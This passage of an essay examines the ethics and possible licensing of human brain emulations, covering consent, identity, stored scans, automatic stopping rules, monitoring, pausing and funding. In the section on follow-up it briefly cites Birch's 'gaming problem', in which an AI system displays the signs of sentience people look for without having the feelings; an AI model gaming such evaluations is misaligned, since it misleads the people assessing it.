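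Some checks could come earlier. Carboncopies, the foundation where Linssen and Koene work, generates artificial brains whose structure it knows exactly, so that researchers can see where their reconstruction methods fail. Testing on them could reduce errors in the third step and perhaps the fourth without using anyone's brain, but it could not show what a run would be like for a person.

### Animals first, and the case for stopping

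Sandberg's *Ethics of brain emulations* begins from uncertainty about whether emulations can have experiences. He came to the question as a computational neuroscientist. According to Live Science's *Uploading the Mind*, he realised one evening that he was deleting a neural network by switching off his computer. He decided that the network mattered less than the bacteria under his shoes, but that a sufficiently complex one might deserve concern.

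For animals he proposes a principle of analogy, under which researchers would judge the treatment of an emulated animal as they would judge the same treatment of the real one. IEET's *How much should we care for virtual mice?* (2015) summarises a talk in which he gave the reason. If an experiment would be too painful for a living mouse, it may be too painful for an emulated one, and since nobody can know, it is better to be cautious. Virtual animals therefore could not simply replace real ones in painful research.

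Live Science expects researchers to emulate animals before humans. That order makes sense because errors that caused seizures or disrupted movement would show up in a mouse, and researchers could learn to correct them. But an emulated mouse that ran a maze normally could not report a vague sense of dread, or that its memories felt like someone else's. The rabbits used in IVF research before it was tried in humans could not report such experiences either.

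Sandberg asks when it would be acceptable to "kill" or "revive" a human emulation, and what happens if researchers stop one copy while others keep running, according to the publisher's summary, *Can software suffer?* (2014). Gizmodo reports a harder question. If an emulation has human rights but its life is not worth experiencing, should its makers end it, or store it indefinitely in case someone can help it later?

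Thomas Metzinger, a German philosopher, would avoid the question by banning research on artificial consciousness altogether. Chomanski (2022), in *Sims and Vulnerability*, sets out the worry behind this and similar positions:

1. Engineering mistakes could cause an artificial mind to suffer.
2. Researchers may be unable to tell whether a system is conscious, or what its experiences are like.
3. They would then not know about the suffering, and so could not stop it.
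4. The total could be enormous.

The fourth step is easy to believe for software. The forum post estimates that emulations could run at up to five times normal speed. A faulty emulation left running at that speed over a 60-hour weekend would have 12.5 days of experience, and ten copies would have 125 days in total.

The second step is less convincing for human emulations than for other artificial minds, because a human emulation that worked well could tell the researchers it was in pain. Metzinger's argument is therefore strongest against trial and error with damaged emulations, which might be unable to communicate. It is a good reason not to find the parameters for a human brain by repeatedly running an emulation of one. Its support for a permanent ban is more doubtful. Chomanski objects that a ban would give up any benefits and could push the work to unscrupulous people.

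He also warns that even if researchers could prevent needless suffering, anyone with access to the computer could copy, alter or erase the emulation. An adult mind would then be as dependent on others as a small child, perhaps for its whole existence. Chomanski concludes that whether it is right to create such a person depends largely on whether others can be trusted not to abuse this power.

### If an emulation would not be conscious

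All these worries assume that a computed brain could feel something, which some philosophers doubt. Chomanski describes an argument by Eric Mandelbaum that consciousness may depend on how living neurons convert information between electrical and chemical forms, or on the material of the brain itself. *From Simulating to Duplicating the Brain* distinguishes a simulation, which shares only mathematical structure with its target, from a duplicate, which shares the relevant causal processes. On this view, a computer could calculate the activity of a brain in pain without anyone feeling pain, just as it can calculate the course of a storm without producing rain.

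If this is right, the emulation needs no protection for its own sake. Researchers could run it and erase it as they liked, and the non-identity problem would not arise, since no new subject would exist. But the scanned person would need more protection. Someone who agreed to the scan hoping to wake up afterwards would have been hoping for something impossible. If she had also agreed to die earlier so that her brain could be better preserved, she would have lost part of her life for nothing.

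An unconscious emulation could still pass every fidelity test. If it reproduced all the relevant activity, it would also reproduce the scanned person's sincere-sounding claims to be conscious, and might beg the researchers not to switch it off. The researchers therefore could not tell from what it said which side was right.

Mandelbaum's argument also has a weaker and a stronger version. In the weaker version, consciousness needs chemical details inside neurons, so current models would lack it but a much more detailed one might not. In the stronger version, it needs living tissue, so no software would ever have it. A group that relied on the weaker version would have to reconsider whether its models could be conscious each time they improved.

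Repeated runs do not average out this uncertainty. Suppose a review committee thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that an emulation of this kind is conscious, and that if it is, 30 per cent of trial runs would be distressing. Any one run then has a 3 per cent chance of being distressing. Over 100 runs, there is a 90 per cent chance that none are distressing and a 10 per cent chance that about 30 are, rather than a likely total of three.

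### Whose consent counts

Even if the emulation were conscious, it would still be unclear whether it was the person whose brain was scanned or someone new. The answer determines whether the subject consented to the risk and whether the non-identity problem applies.

On the first description, the emulation is the scanned person, who has survived in a new form. She existed before the decision, so the non-identity problem does not arise. A bad run would harm her just as a botched operation would, and her own consent counts. Chomanski notes that if emulation preserves identity, people could also arrange for their own protection before the scan. But she could hardly know what she was consenting to. Linssen and Koene expect a person's needs and desires to change after emulation, so researchers should treat her earlier consent as permission to begin and ask her again once she can answer. Linssen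 and Koene also discuss an emulated person who is suffering and asks the operator to end the simulation and destroy the backups, which they compare to euthanasia. If the emulation is the person who signed the consent form, she keeps her right to withdraw from the study.

Copying an emulation complicates consent. Two emulations from one scan would soon have different experiences, and one might want to stop while the other wanted to go on. Both would remember giving consent, but neither could withdraw it for the other.

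On the second description, the emulation is a new person with the scanned person's memories. The scanned person can consent to the use of her brain and to someone else learning her secrets, much as an egg donor consents to the use of her eggs. But she cannot accept, on the new person's behalf, the risks of being emulated. Chomanski describes creating an emulation as imposing vulnerability without consent, since nobody can ask the emulation beforehand. If the new life is worth living, the non-identity problem arises as it does with IVF.

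An IVF child takes years to reach an age at which consent means much. A successful emulation would wake with an adult's understanding, so researchers could ask within minutes whether it wanted to continue. They would have to ask carefully, because the emulation would remember signing the consent form and might feel bound by it, even though someone else signed it if the emulation is a new person.

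On the third description, the emulation is too damaged to be the scanned person or anyone else who could understand the question. It might have fragments of her memory, or only fear and pain. No one's advance consent is adequate here. The scanned person may have left instructions to stop any badly damaged run, and researchers should take them seriously because she had thought about the matter. But unlike someone writing an ordinary advance directive, she would not have been deciding on her own behalf. Someone independent of the research group would have to decide in the interests of whatever was running, as a guardian does for a patient who has never been able to decide.

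The argument that the subject is no worse off for having been created is also weakest here, because a few minutes of terror would not be a life worth living. A subject too damaged to count as a person could still suffer, as a mouse can.

Reviewers could not know in advance which description would be true. Fidelity tests might identify the third, but they could not separate the first from the second, because a new person with all the right memories would score as well as the original. The same scan might produce a damaged subject in an early run and a healthy one after corrections. A plan for a first attempt would therefore need the scanned person's consent, a way to ask the emulation for its own consent, and a guardian for a subject who could not answer.

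### A stored scan can wait

The following argument is the author's own and is not taken from the literature. If the Newcastle team had waited for better evidence, different children would probably have been born, but a brain scan can be kept and run later. A group that completed a scan in 2045 could run it that year, or store it until 2065 and run it with more accurate parameters and a better simulated body. If the scan determines who wakes up, waiting would give the same individual a better start, and someone who woke in pain in 2045 could fairly complain that the researchers should have waited.

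This is clearest if the emulation is the scanned person. Postponing the run is then like postponing an operation on a stable patient who feels nothing. If the emulation is a new person, the conclusion depends on what makes two runs the same person. Parfit's Origin View traces a person to one egg and sperm, and by analogy one might trace an emulated person to one scan. But two emulations run at once from a single scan would be two people, like identical twins, so perhaps the runs of 2045 and 2065 would be too. In that case, the person run in 2045 could not have had the better life of the person run in 2065, and the non-identity problem arises again.

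A badly damaged emulation might never have existed if the researchers had waited, but that does not excuse creating it if its life is not worth living.

Researchers can also start waiting too late, after they have already scanned the brain. A better computer cannot recover details that the scan missed, and current electron microscopes miss most of the chemistry. Zanichelli and colleagues point out that chemically fixed tissue can be imaged over arbitrarily long periods. The scanned person might therefore gain more if researchers kept her preserved brain intact until scanning improved than if they scanned it early and stored the files.

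Storage has its own risks. A company can go bankrupt, files can decay, and later generations may have no interest in running an old scan. Suppose an immediate run has a 50 per cent chance of going badly, and twenty years of progress would reduce this to 10 per cent. The value of waiting then depends on the yearly chance of losing the scan:

| Choice | Good run | Bad run | Scan lost |
|---|---|---|---|
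| Run now | 50% | 50% | – |
| Wait 20 years, 1% yearly risk of loss | 74% | 8% | 18% |
| Wait 20 years, 5% yearly risk of loss | 32% | 4% | 64% |

Waiting is plainly better if the scan is stored securely. If storage is poor, waiting makes a good run less likely but still prevents most bad ones. Someone who wanted above all to live again might then choose to be run now, while someone who feared suffering more than death might choose to wait. Unlike a future child, the person to be scanned can state a preference beforehand.

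A stronger objection to waiting is that methods may stop improving if nobody goes first. The chair of the HFEA's expert panel made a similar point about reversal in 2016. Some scan has to be first, and its owner will face risks that later people avoid. But this justifies a first run only after researchers have learned what they can from animals and artificial brains. Until then, they cannot defend haste by saying that the individual's only alternative was never to exist.

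Some of the same reasoning already applies to frozen embryos. If identity begins at fertilisation, a couple who keep an embryo frozen until their clinic improves its methods may benefit the child that embryo becomes. But the benefit is limited, because fertilisation and the first days in culture, which may cause part of the risk of IVF, are already over. Thawing and transfer also use up the embryo, whereas a scan survives every run. A failed first run is therefore less final, but it is also easier for researchers to try again carelessly.

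Chomanski uses frozen embryos in a thought experiment about the abuse of power. A genie offers to let one embryo develop into a child, but only if a man called Balthasar accepts lifelong control over that child's brain. If he refuses, the chance is lost for ever. The case is a poor guide to when a first emulation should be run, because the holder of a stored scan could refuse such terms and wait for better ones.

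## Licensing and follow-up for a human brain emulation

A group with a finished brain scan could choose to wait for better methods, but probably only a regulator could require it to. Britain allows mitochondrial donation only under licence, and a government could likewise require a licence for the first run of a human emulation.

### Existing proposals

The philosopher Jonathan Birch (2024), in *The Edge of Sentience*, proposes a licensing scheme for companies that try to create artificial "sentience candidates", or whose work carries even a small risk of doing so. A system is a sentience candidate if the evidence makes it irresponsible to ignore the possibility that it can feel, and is good enough for people to identify the risks to its welfare and design precautions. To get a licence, a company would have to sign up to a code of good practice, and help pay for writing one if none existed.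 Birch tentatively suggests that the code should require:

- a written rationale, explaining how benefits such as replacing animal experiments might balance the risks;
- an independent panel to evaluate that rationale;
- immediate publication of any behaviour that scientists would treat as a marker of sentience in an animal;
- openness about the work and about how many sentience candidates, of what type, it is producing.

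Birch would count a neuron-by-neuron emulation of an insect, fish or mouse as a sentience candidate if it behaved like the original. Researchers cannot observe that behaviour until they run the emulation, so without the words "even a small risk", the first run would need no licence.

Birch prefers licensing to Thomas Metzinger's proposed ban until 2050, because a ban would give up potential benefits and a milder measure might reduce the risk enough. He concedes that some kind of moratorium is probably safest. The philosopher Susan Schneider would give any AI that may be conscious the same legal protection as other sentient beings. Birch points out that this could achieve very little in a country where laboratory rats have no protection.

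People who want emulation to succeed have also begun to write principles. The Carboncopies Foundation's *Ethics Framework* covers personal identity, moral status, fair access, and safety and oversight. It calls for oversight mechanisms "before they are needed" and invites public comment. The aims are sensible, but a regulator would need to turn them into conditions an inspector could check.

In March 2026, Eon Systems demonstrated a computer model built from a fruit fly's wiring map and connected to a simulated body. In response, the Observer Research Foundation (2026), an Indian think tank, urged policymakers to prepare governance tools. Bradley and Saad (2025) argue in *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment* that developers should delay systems that merit moral consideration until they can make those systems safe without mistreating them.

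### What a licence would contain

The terms below are a sketch that adapts British rules on embryos and animals, not a published scheme.

Before licensing a human brain emulation, a regulator would want evidence from emulated animals, the nearest equivalent of the embryo experiments that the HFEA asked for. Emulating a mouse no longer looks out of reach. Asimov Press's *Building Brains on a Computer* cites a 2023 Wellcome Trust report that expected a full map of a mouse's neural connections to take up to 17 years and cost at least 7 billion dollars, mostly for people to correct the tracing, but suggests that five years and 100 million dollars might now be enough. Since a good mouse emulation might suffer, this preparatory research would need its own licence.

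The licence should also forbid researchers from tuning a human emulation by running it repeatedly. Bradley and Saad imagine a company that does this with "Emma", an emulation averaged from the scans of thousands of volunteers. After the equivalent of several million years of brain activity, Emma is in a state like dreaming or psychosis, and she needs about another million years before she can think coherently. Emma is a thought experiment, but nothing in an ordinary software project would prevent such a case. A regulator could require researchers to settle the parameters on animals and on small pieces of modelled human tissue. If that did not produce a convincing human model, the regulator should refuse the licence.

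Licensing should also cover the site and the team. The Nuffield Council on Bioethics' *Neural organoids* explains that British animal research requires separate licences for the establishment, the researcher and the project, and that a local body must review each project. Inspecting a building would achieve less with an emulation, which someone could alter from another country. The licence should therefore name everyone who can start, copy or edit the emulation, and require a log of their actions that they cannot change. A separate body should hold the scan, much as a tissue bank holds cells. These rules could work because running a human emulation at normal speed would need at least 10,000 high-end chips, and a cluster of that size is hard to hide.

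Approving every run separately would be much harder, because an emulation team could do four ten-second runs in a minute, while the HFEA has approved about four patients a year for mitochondrial donation. A committee could instead approve a short programme for one named scan, limit the number of copies, their speed, their total experience and the range of parameters, and require a new application for any change beyond those limits. It would lose some control over individual runs, but it could still prevent an open-ended search like Emma's.

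The British test of a future child's welfare is mostly about the parents, and that part would apply well to an emulation's operators. A committee could ask whether the operators have neglected earlier emulations, who could overrule them, and whether they have money for long-term care. It would know much less about how the emulation would feel. Zanichelli and colleagues describe a disagreement over whether an emulation needs a close copy of its original body or just a generic one that the simulated brain could adapt to. The committee should at least see an emulated animal adapt to a new body before it accepts that a generic one is enough.

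Reporting would follow Birch's third and fourth conditions, but it would be harder to keep anonymous. A birth total can be published without identifying any child, whereas everyone may know whose brain the first emulation came from. The public should learn how many runs took place, how long they lasted and why any of them stopped. The emulation's memories and private conversations should go only to an independent panel with a duty of confidence. British animal research already uses this arrangement to protect commercial secrets.

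### How much experience fits into a day

A licence should count time as the emulation experiences it. Suppose a team runs ten copies at 100 times normal speed for one day:

10 copies × 100 subjective days each = 1,000 subjective days

If the team sends the regulator a safety report every evening, each copy will have lived through 100 days before the first report arrives. A copy that began to suffer just after the start would have suffered for more than three months by then. Running the copies faster increases how long each one suffers before anybody notices, and running more of them increases the number who suffer.

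The hundredfold speed is an extreme case. The forum post *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* estimated five times normal speed at most, and early runs could be much slower. Bradley and Saad mention a supercomputer simulation of a human-scale cerebellum, the part of the brain that coordinates movement, that ran 600 times slower than real time.

| Speed | Each copy's experience between daily reports | Real time for one subjective hour |
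|---|---|---|
| 1/600 of normal | 2.4 minutes | 25 days |
| Normal | 1 day | 1 hour |
| 5 times normal | 5 days | 12 minutes |
| 100 times normal | 100 days | 36 seconds |

Running the emulation slowly is therefore a protection. At 1/600 of normal speed, a daily report would be frequent enough for most purposes. Conversation would be tedious, because a ten-second answer would take 100 minutes, but the researchers would have time to think about each answer.

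At 100 times normal speed, even a person watching the screen would be too slow. If an operator took ten minutes to notice distress and act, each copy would endure nearly 17 more hours. The computer has to stop the run itself, and people can decide afterwards whether to continue. A suitable stopping rule might be:

1. Begin with one copy, at normal speed or slower.
2. Pause automatically if the emulation asks to stop, if it stops responding, if its activity goes outside limits set beforehand, or if the monitoring software fails.
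3. Pause in any case after a fixed amount of subjective time, at first perhaps one minute. Continue only if someone outside the team agrees.
4. Lengthen the interval gradually, and only after uneventful runs.
5. When several copies are running and one triggers a pause, pause them all.

The last step is necessary because copies from one scan share its faults. For the same reason, ten good runs from one scan are much weaker evidence than good runs from ten different scans.

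The third step makes high speeds nearly pointless. If the interval is one subjective hour and each review takes half an hour, a copy that runs at 100 times normal speed averages only about twice normal speed. The regulator should expect a team in a hurry to press for longer intervals.

False alarms would cause additional pauses. A monitor that checked each copy once every subjective minute would make 1.44 million checks in 1,000 subjective days. If one check in 10,000 wrongly signalled distress, the monitor would cause about 144 needless pauses. That is acceptable for a first run because a paused emulation experiences nothing.

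Choosing the limits in the second step is the hardest part. Researchers could measure every simulated neuron but would still need to know which patterns of activity indicate suffering, although *The Mousing Problem* (2026), an unreviewed preprint prompted by the fruit fly demonstration, argues that emulation makes digital suffering measurable. China's 2025 guidelines on organoids, small laboratory-grown tissues that model organs, have a similar gap. According to the Nuffield Council, they call for researchers to monitor brain organoids for signs of consciousness with electrical recordings and other markers, but give no numerical thresholds. The Council thinks such signs should trigger closer ethical scrutiny rather than automatically end the research. An automatic pause suits that approach because it allows time for the scrutiny.

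### Follow-up when the subject can answer

Unlike researchers who follow IVF children, an emulation team could ask its subject from the start how it felt, and could record the whole simulated brain for as long as it ran. The emulation could refuse to answer questions, but it could not withdraw from the recording.

Researchers could keep such a record until someone learns to read a person's thoughts from it, so a memory that an emulation declines to discuss today might be exposed in twenty years. Curtis reports in *Safeguarding human agency in the age of neurotechnology* that UNESCO's 194 member states adopted a recommendation in November 2025 that affirms mental privacy and cognitive liberty. Its drafters were concerned with devices that interact with human minds, and an emulated mind would need at least as much protection.

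One solution is to separate safety monitoring from research. The safety monitor would record a few signals, store them briefly and operate without the emulation's agreement, since nobody can ask the emulation before its first run. Researchers would need the emulation's permission to store anything more, and would have to delete that data if the emulation later withdrew permission. They would lose some data as a result, including data that might help the next emulation.

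The emulation's reports about itself would also need careful handling. Birch warns of a "gaming problem" in AI, in which a system shows the signs of sentience that people look for without having the feelings. With an emulation, the opposite mistake, overlooking real feelings, is more dangerous. If a team adjusted the parameters until the emulation stopped complaining of pain, the emulation might still be in pain. A regulator could reduce this risk by keeping some welfare tests secret from the team.

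An emulation might also be afraid to complain to people who could edit or delete it. Carboncopies' website *Ethics of Whole Brain Emulation* has a form anyone can use to submit an ethical concern to the foundation's ethics team for review. An emulation should similarly have a way to reach a guardian whom the operators do not employ. In Bradley and Saad's story, the company secretly puts Emma into virtual situations to test her. An emulation that suspected this could not tell whether a button marked "stop" was real, so the guardian must never take part in a deception.

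Some emulations might be unable to say anything. Birch describes Kate Bainbridge, who was 26 when an inflammation of her brain and spinal cord left her unresponsive for about five months. Her doctors presumed she was unconscious, and nobody explained her feeding tube to her. When she could use a keyboard, she described how frightened she had been and how she had tried to hold her breath to escape the pain. Birch concludes that doctors should treat signs of pain in such patients as they would in anyone else. The same rule would suit a silent emulation, and treatment could begin by pausing it. Gizmodo's *Would it be evil to build a functional brain* reports that Sandberg has suggested virtual painkillers for emulated mice. However, a badly modelled drug might suppress the signs of pain without relieving it.

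### Pausing, restoring and deleting

Pausing an emulation does it no harm if the computer saves its exact state and someone restarts it soon. During a long pause, its friends and family grow older without it, which is a loss to the emulation. If nobody ever restarts it, the pause is much the same as death for the emulation.

Researchers should always pause an emulation immediately when it asks to stop, but they cannot then ask what it wants next without running it again. They could partly avoid this problem by asking it at the start, while it is comfortable, what it would want after a pause. A request for permanent deletion should require more confirmation, which the guardian might seek in several short runs unless those runs were themselves painful.

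Restoring an emulation to an earlier state can undo a problem, but it also erases everything the emulation has experienced since then. In the example above, restoring all ten copies to their state that morning would erase 1,000 days of memories, including any friendships they had formed. *Practitioner forecasts of technological progress in biostasis* (2025), a survey of people who work on long-term preservation, notes that some supporters of emulation consider each branch a distinct person from the moment it splits off. On their view, stopping one branch for good is a death, even if an earlier copy survives. Someone who sees the copies as one continuing person might compare the loss to amnesia.

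A licence can leave that dispute open and require the team to save the latest state before restoring an earlier one, so that nothing is lost for good. The longer a branch has run, the stronger the reasons should be for leaving it paused. There may be little to lose in the first few seconds of a confused run, but leaving a branch paused after 100 days would interrupt a life.

Damaged emulations would be the hardest cases. Sandberg told Live Science that researchers would have a duty to care for them, and that ethics might forbid switching them off. Storing them seems better than deleting them or letting them continue to suffer, provided they are not then forgotten. The regulator could keep a public count of stored emulations and require a review of each one every few years.

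### Who pays

An emulation would cost 175 million to 700 million dollars a year to run, and it probably could not earn that much. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* expects purpose-built AI to outcompete emulations at cognitive work. A company might therefore lose interest soon after announcing its success.

Some people with brain implants have already lost support for their devices when the makers closed or withdrew it, according to a 2022 report in *Nature* cited by Curtis. An emulation would depend on its maker for everything, and if the maker went bankrupt, its creditors might regard the emulation as an asset to sell. The licence should therefore put the emulation and its care fund in the hands of an independent trust before the first long run.

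The size of the fund depends on what it must cover. Running the emulation for ten years at those prices would cost 1.75 billion to 7 billion dollars, which few groups could set aside. If computing costs halved every two years, the yearly bill after two decades would be about 170,000 to 680,000 dollars. A trust could therefore afford to store the emulation and restart it later, but the emulation would wake twenty years after it was stored. If a group can pay only for storage and a later restart, a regulator should restrict it to very short runs or make it wait until it can afford to keep the emulation running after the experiment.

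### Objections to licensing

Birch admits that deciding which AI research a licence should cover is difficult. Emulation is easier because the model copies a known brain, but its boundaries are still unclear. Under a rule based on the number of neurons, the cerebellum simulation would need a licence because it had about 68 billion, though it copied no particular person. An emulated mouse, with about 70 million, might not need one. A rule based on one person's consent would be hard to apply to Emma, who has thousands of sources. A company could also avoid the word "emulation" by calling its product a digital duplicate. *Ethics of ‘digital duplicates’ or AI simulations of real people* (2026) recommends treating such duplicates as tools, which makes sense for a chatbot trained on someone's letters but not for a copy of their brain.

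A better rule would cover any run of a model whose wiring comes from scans of human brains and whose size exceeds a threshold that a regulator could revise. That would include Emma and exclude the chatbot. It would not cover a human-like mind designed without a scan, which would need a different law.

A second objection is that code can cross borders. John Zhang's team had to freeze an embryo and send it to Mexico, but someone could send any number of copies of a scan anywhere. The Nuffield Council recommends that British tissue banks refuse to supply foreign projects that would break British law or ethical standards. The body that held a scan could follow the same policy and let researchers run the model only on its own computers. This would protect the people it had scanned unless someone stole a copy. It could not stop another country from scanning its own volunteers, and only an international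 agreement could deal with that.

Licensing might also come too soon. Detailed licence conditions could persuade investors and volunteers that running a human brain emulation was acceptable in principle before anyone had shown that it was. *Whole brain emulation*, a profile by the careers charity 80,000 Hours, describes governance research as potentially important but expresses uncertainty about whether speeding up the technology would be good. The Nuffield Council rejected new legislation on brain organoids for now because the organoids are too simple to suggest a capacity for sentience. It worried that early rules might be disproportionate, but also that a scandal could lead to hasty ones.

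That reasoning suits organoids, whose complexity is growing step by step. A human emulation could go from a stored file to a possible person in an afternoon. Birch's "run-ahead principle", under which regulation should stay ahead of the risks that current technology poses, fits this case better. But following it does not require issuing licences. A government could ban human runs now and leave any exception to a later vote, as the British Parliament did with mitochondrial donation. It could wait to draft the licence until there are animal results to judge.
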